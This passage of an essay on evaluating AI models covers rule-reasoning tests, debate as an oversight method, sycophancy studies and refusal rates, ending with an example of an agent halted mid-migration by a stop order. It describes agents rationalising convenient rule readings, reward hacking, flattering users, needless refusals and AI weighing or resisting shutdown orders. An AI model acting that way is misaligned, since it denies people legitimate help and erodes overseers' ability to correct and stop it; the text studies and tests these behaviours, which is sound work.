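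One successor adds worked cases to the rules, much as courts rely on precedent. *Reasoning over Precedents Alongside Statutes* (2026) gives an example in which Llama 3 8B refused a harmful request without reasoning. When it reasoned over a detailed set of rules, it made several mistakes and did not refuse. With simple rules and a few illustrative cases, it reasoned correctly and refused. This is one example from a small model, but larger models also seem to benefit from knowing how a rule applies to a case. Guo and Wolfe found that GPT-5 Thinking graded answers against the whole Model Spec more accurately when it had a short note on what compliance meant for each prompt.

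A developer could check for lawyerly reading by taking an ambiguous rule and writing two tasks, one that the agent can finish only if it reads the rule narrowly and one that it can finish only if it reads the rule broadly. An agent that reads the rule honestly should interpret it the same way in both tasks, while an agent that switches to whichever reading lets it finish is rationalising. Reasoning over rules also makes answers slower, and *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?* treats it as an open question whether such reasoning holds up in varied and hostile situations.

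### Restoring the opponent and the judge

Debate divides the jobs of arguing, replying and deciding, which so far one model has had to do alone. In 2018 Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed that two AI systems argue for opposing answers and that a person or a weaker model then choose between the answers. They hoped that lying convincingly would be harder than exposing a lie.

In the best-known test of debate, by Akbir Khan and colleagues in 2024, the debaters could read a text that the judge could not. Rennard and colleagues report that weaker AI judges reached 76 percent accuracy with debate, well above their accuracy with consultancy, in which a single model argues for one answer. A user who reads one requested brief is in much the same position as a judge in a consultancy. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) notes that when human judges went wrong in an earlier consultancy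 experiment, it was often because the consultant had obscured the relevant evidence. However, part of the benefit of debate in these studies came from debaters quoting a text hidden from the judge. Zachary Kenton and colleagues found smaller gains in 2024 when judges could see everything.

In these experiments, "lying" meant defending the wrong answer, whatever the debater believed. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive*, used 145 subjective questions instead, mostly moral dilemmas, and first recorded which side each of four models favoured. Three of their four main findings concern the debaters' own views:

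- When the researchers described a judge whose outlook conflicted with a model's own view, the model often chose to defend the judge's side instead. It rarely switched sides without such a description.
- Models won more often when they argued for what they believed.
- When GPT-5 compared single arguments by the same model, it rated those that went against the model's beliefs as clearer and more relevant.

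Carro and colleagues take the second finding as support for the idea that lying is harder. This seems premature, because the judge, Claude 3.5 Haiku, chose the same side of a question about 80 percent of the time regardless of who argued it. If the judge shared many of the debaters' opinions, the debaters would win more often when arguing for those opinions, even if they argued both sides equally well. The other two findings have clearer practical implications. Organisers should not tell debaters what the judge thinks, and a judge should not treat polish as a sign of sincerity. Speaking second also gave debaters a large advantage, so both sides should submit their arguments at the same time.

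People appear to benefit from debate. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, asked people about unfamiliar scientific and technological developments, such as supersonic aircraft. Accuracy rose from 41 to 58 percent among those who read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, though about two in five of their answers were still wrong. Among those who heard a single advocate, accuracy went from 51 to 49 percent, a change small enough to be chance. The debate group started lower and had more room to improve, so the real contrast is probably smaller than these figures suggest.

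AI judges were less consistent. GPT-5.2 improved from 85 to 90 percent, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85 to 79 percent, a drop that may be due to chance. Elasky and colleagues offer a possible explanation, though it is tentative because they tested only five pairings. In their experiments, debate helped only when the critic was better than the judge at spotting wrong answers and the judge checked the critic's claims. In the two pairings where debate failed, the judge tended to summarise the critic's objection as if it were testimony.

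Debate can also be part of training. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) reports that debate training reduced reward hacking, in which a model learns to earn a high score without doing what the score was meant to measure. Running a debate for every chat would take a lot of compute, so debate seems most worthwhile for important decisions that can wait and that depend on facts a judge can check.

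### Equal on values, unequal on facts

A tester can check whether any of these measures works by sending pairs of opposing requests, some about values and some about facts. If two users ask for opposite essays about a tax, the model should write both equally well, but it should not do so if they ask for opposite essays about whether vaccines cause autism.

Pradhan and colleagues provide a useful way to score such pairs, although they applied it only to contested questions. Let *a* be how strongly the reply favours one answer when the user leans towards it, and *b* how strongly it favours that same answer when the user leans the other way, each on a scale from −4 to 4. Then

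*m* = (*a* + *b*) / 2 and *d* = (*a* − *b*) / 2.

*m* measures how strongly the model favours that answer regardless of what the user wants, and *d* measures how far the reply follows the user. If a model strongly supports whatever each user leans towards, *a* is 4 and *b* is −4, so *m* is 0 and *d* is 4. If it gives both users the same firm answer, *m* is 4 and *d* is 0.

For a factual question, we can measure both scores against the better-supported answer. A good model's results should then depend on the question and the request:

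| Request | Question of value | Question of fact |
|---|---|---|
| "Argue my side" | *m* near 0, *d* high | *m* clearly above 0 |
| "Help me decide" | *m* and *d* both near 0 | *m* high, *d* near 0 |

A model that supplies justification on demand would have *m* near 0 and *d* near 4 in every cell. For briefs on contested questions, the six models averaged a *d* of 3.87, which is desirable for that task. When users asked for help with policy questions, Claude Sonnet 5 and Muse Glimmer scored near zero on both measures, three models mostly followed the user, and Grok 4.6 leaned towards its own view. Empty hedging can also produce scores near zero, so testers must also check whether the replies were useful. Many questions mix facts and values, and testers need to split these into factual and value parts before scoring them.

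### Taking both sides of a quarrel

*ELEPHANT*, a study of social sycophancy by Cheng, Yu and colleagues (2026), includes the best-known paired test of advice. Social sycophancy means protecting a user's self-image when criticism would be warranted. The researchers took 1,591 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. In each case, readers had decided that the writer was not. They had GPT-4o retell each story from the other person's point of view, then asked 11 models for a verdict on both versions.

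On average, the models told both people they were not in the wrong in 48 percent of cases. The rate was 15 percent for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Flash, 22 percent for GPT-5, 40 percent for GPT-4o, and between 49 and 68 percent for the seven open-weight models.

The design is clever because it requires only a consistent moral answer, not a correct one. But the models had to choose between two verdicts, and in some quarrels nobody is really at fault. A retelling may also leave out the detail that made the other person look bad, and then the two accounts wouldn't require different verdicts. A model that blamed both people every time would be inconsistent but still score a perfect zero, so a fair test should count that inconsistency too.

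Klem and Peters (2026), in *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models*, repeated the test with newer models and 1,000 pairs of stories. They compared the interface that developers use, called an API, with the consumer apps, which they tested in May 2026. The share of conflicts in which each model cleared both people was:

| Model | Developer interface | Consumer app |
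|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 11% | 21% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 22% | 38% |
| ChatGPT-5.3 | 20% | 45% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 82% | 43% |

The study could not determine why the same model behaved so differently. Hidden instructions that make consumer apps warmer could be the cause, though they would not explain DeepSeek. Whatever the cause, a developer who tests only through the API may miss much of what the public sees. *Measuring Moral Sycophancy Is Harder Than It Looks*, Wang's five-week student project, found less of this behaviour in DeepSeek R1, which reasons before it answers, so reasoning may help.

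Simple remedies have not worked well. When Cheng and colleagues told models to be less validating where appropriate, the models tended to apply the instruction to nearly every request or to hardly any. Rewriting the user's story in the third person lowered GPT-4o's rate of siding with both people only from 40 to 35 percent. Training may be part of the cause, because the answers people preferred in several standard datasets were slightly more validating than the ones they rejected.

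### Counting refusals

A model that refused every request would never justify anything unsound, so these tests also need to record refusals. Llama 4 Maverick declined 9 percent of the political requests in Anthropic's Paired Prompts. At that rate, if a million people made similar requests, 90,000 would get no answer, and nearly all of them probably wanted something harmless. Grok 4 declined almost none of the same requests, so most of Llama's refusals were avoidable.

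A tester also has to distinguish refusing to answer from declining to take sides. *Measuring Opinion Bias and Sycophancy via LLM-based Persuasion* (2026) has a simulated user press a model over five turns, then labels the outcome as agreement, disagreement, neutrality or refusal. A reply counts as neutral only if the model engaged with both sides. Using several turns also identifies models that start out balanced but give way under pressure, which a single-message test would miss.

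### The student's speech and the agent's message

Suppose the debate student asks for the best case for letting AI systems resist shutdown. The model considers both sides and forms its own view, perhaps that people should be able to stop AI systems even when doing so may be a mistake. It then writes the speech under a heading such as "Proposition speech, one side only", making the case as forcefully as it can without inventing disasters.

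Below the student's speech, the model adds the best reply to it: a system free to ignore stop orders can also ignore correct ones, which would make its mistakes much harder to fix. She needs this anyway, because her opponent will probably say it. If she asks what the model thinks, it tells her. A classmate on the opposing side should get an equally good speech, and refusing either of them would protect nobody. If she also asked for a working method of evading shutdown on a real system, the model would leave that out, which wouldn't weaken the speech.

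The agent partway through moving payroll records should stop before it replies, because a fixed limit already requires it to stop when an authorised operator tells it to. It might then write to the operator: "I have stopped with about half the payroll records moved. According to a document in the folder, leaving them like this will delay pay for 4,000 employees, but I have not confirmed that. I can finish the move or restore the old files. Which would you like?"

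This message gives the operator the case for continuing, including its source and weak point, and ways to either undo or finish the work. A second model could check the document's claims before anyone restarts the job, but the agent should stop without waiting for that check, because the files would keep moving in the meantime.

A developer can test this by repeating the same stop order and changing only the document, which contains a strong argument for continuing, a weak one, or nothing on the matter. The agent should stop every time, though its message to the operator should change. If it stops less often as the argument improves, it is treating the order as one more consideration to weigh. The developer should also include runs in which a document mentions stopping but nobody gives an order, because an agent that halts whenever it reads the word "stop" would be of little use.
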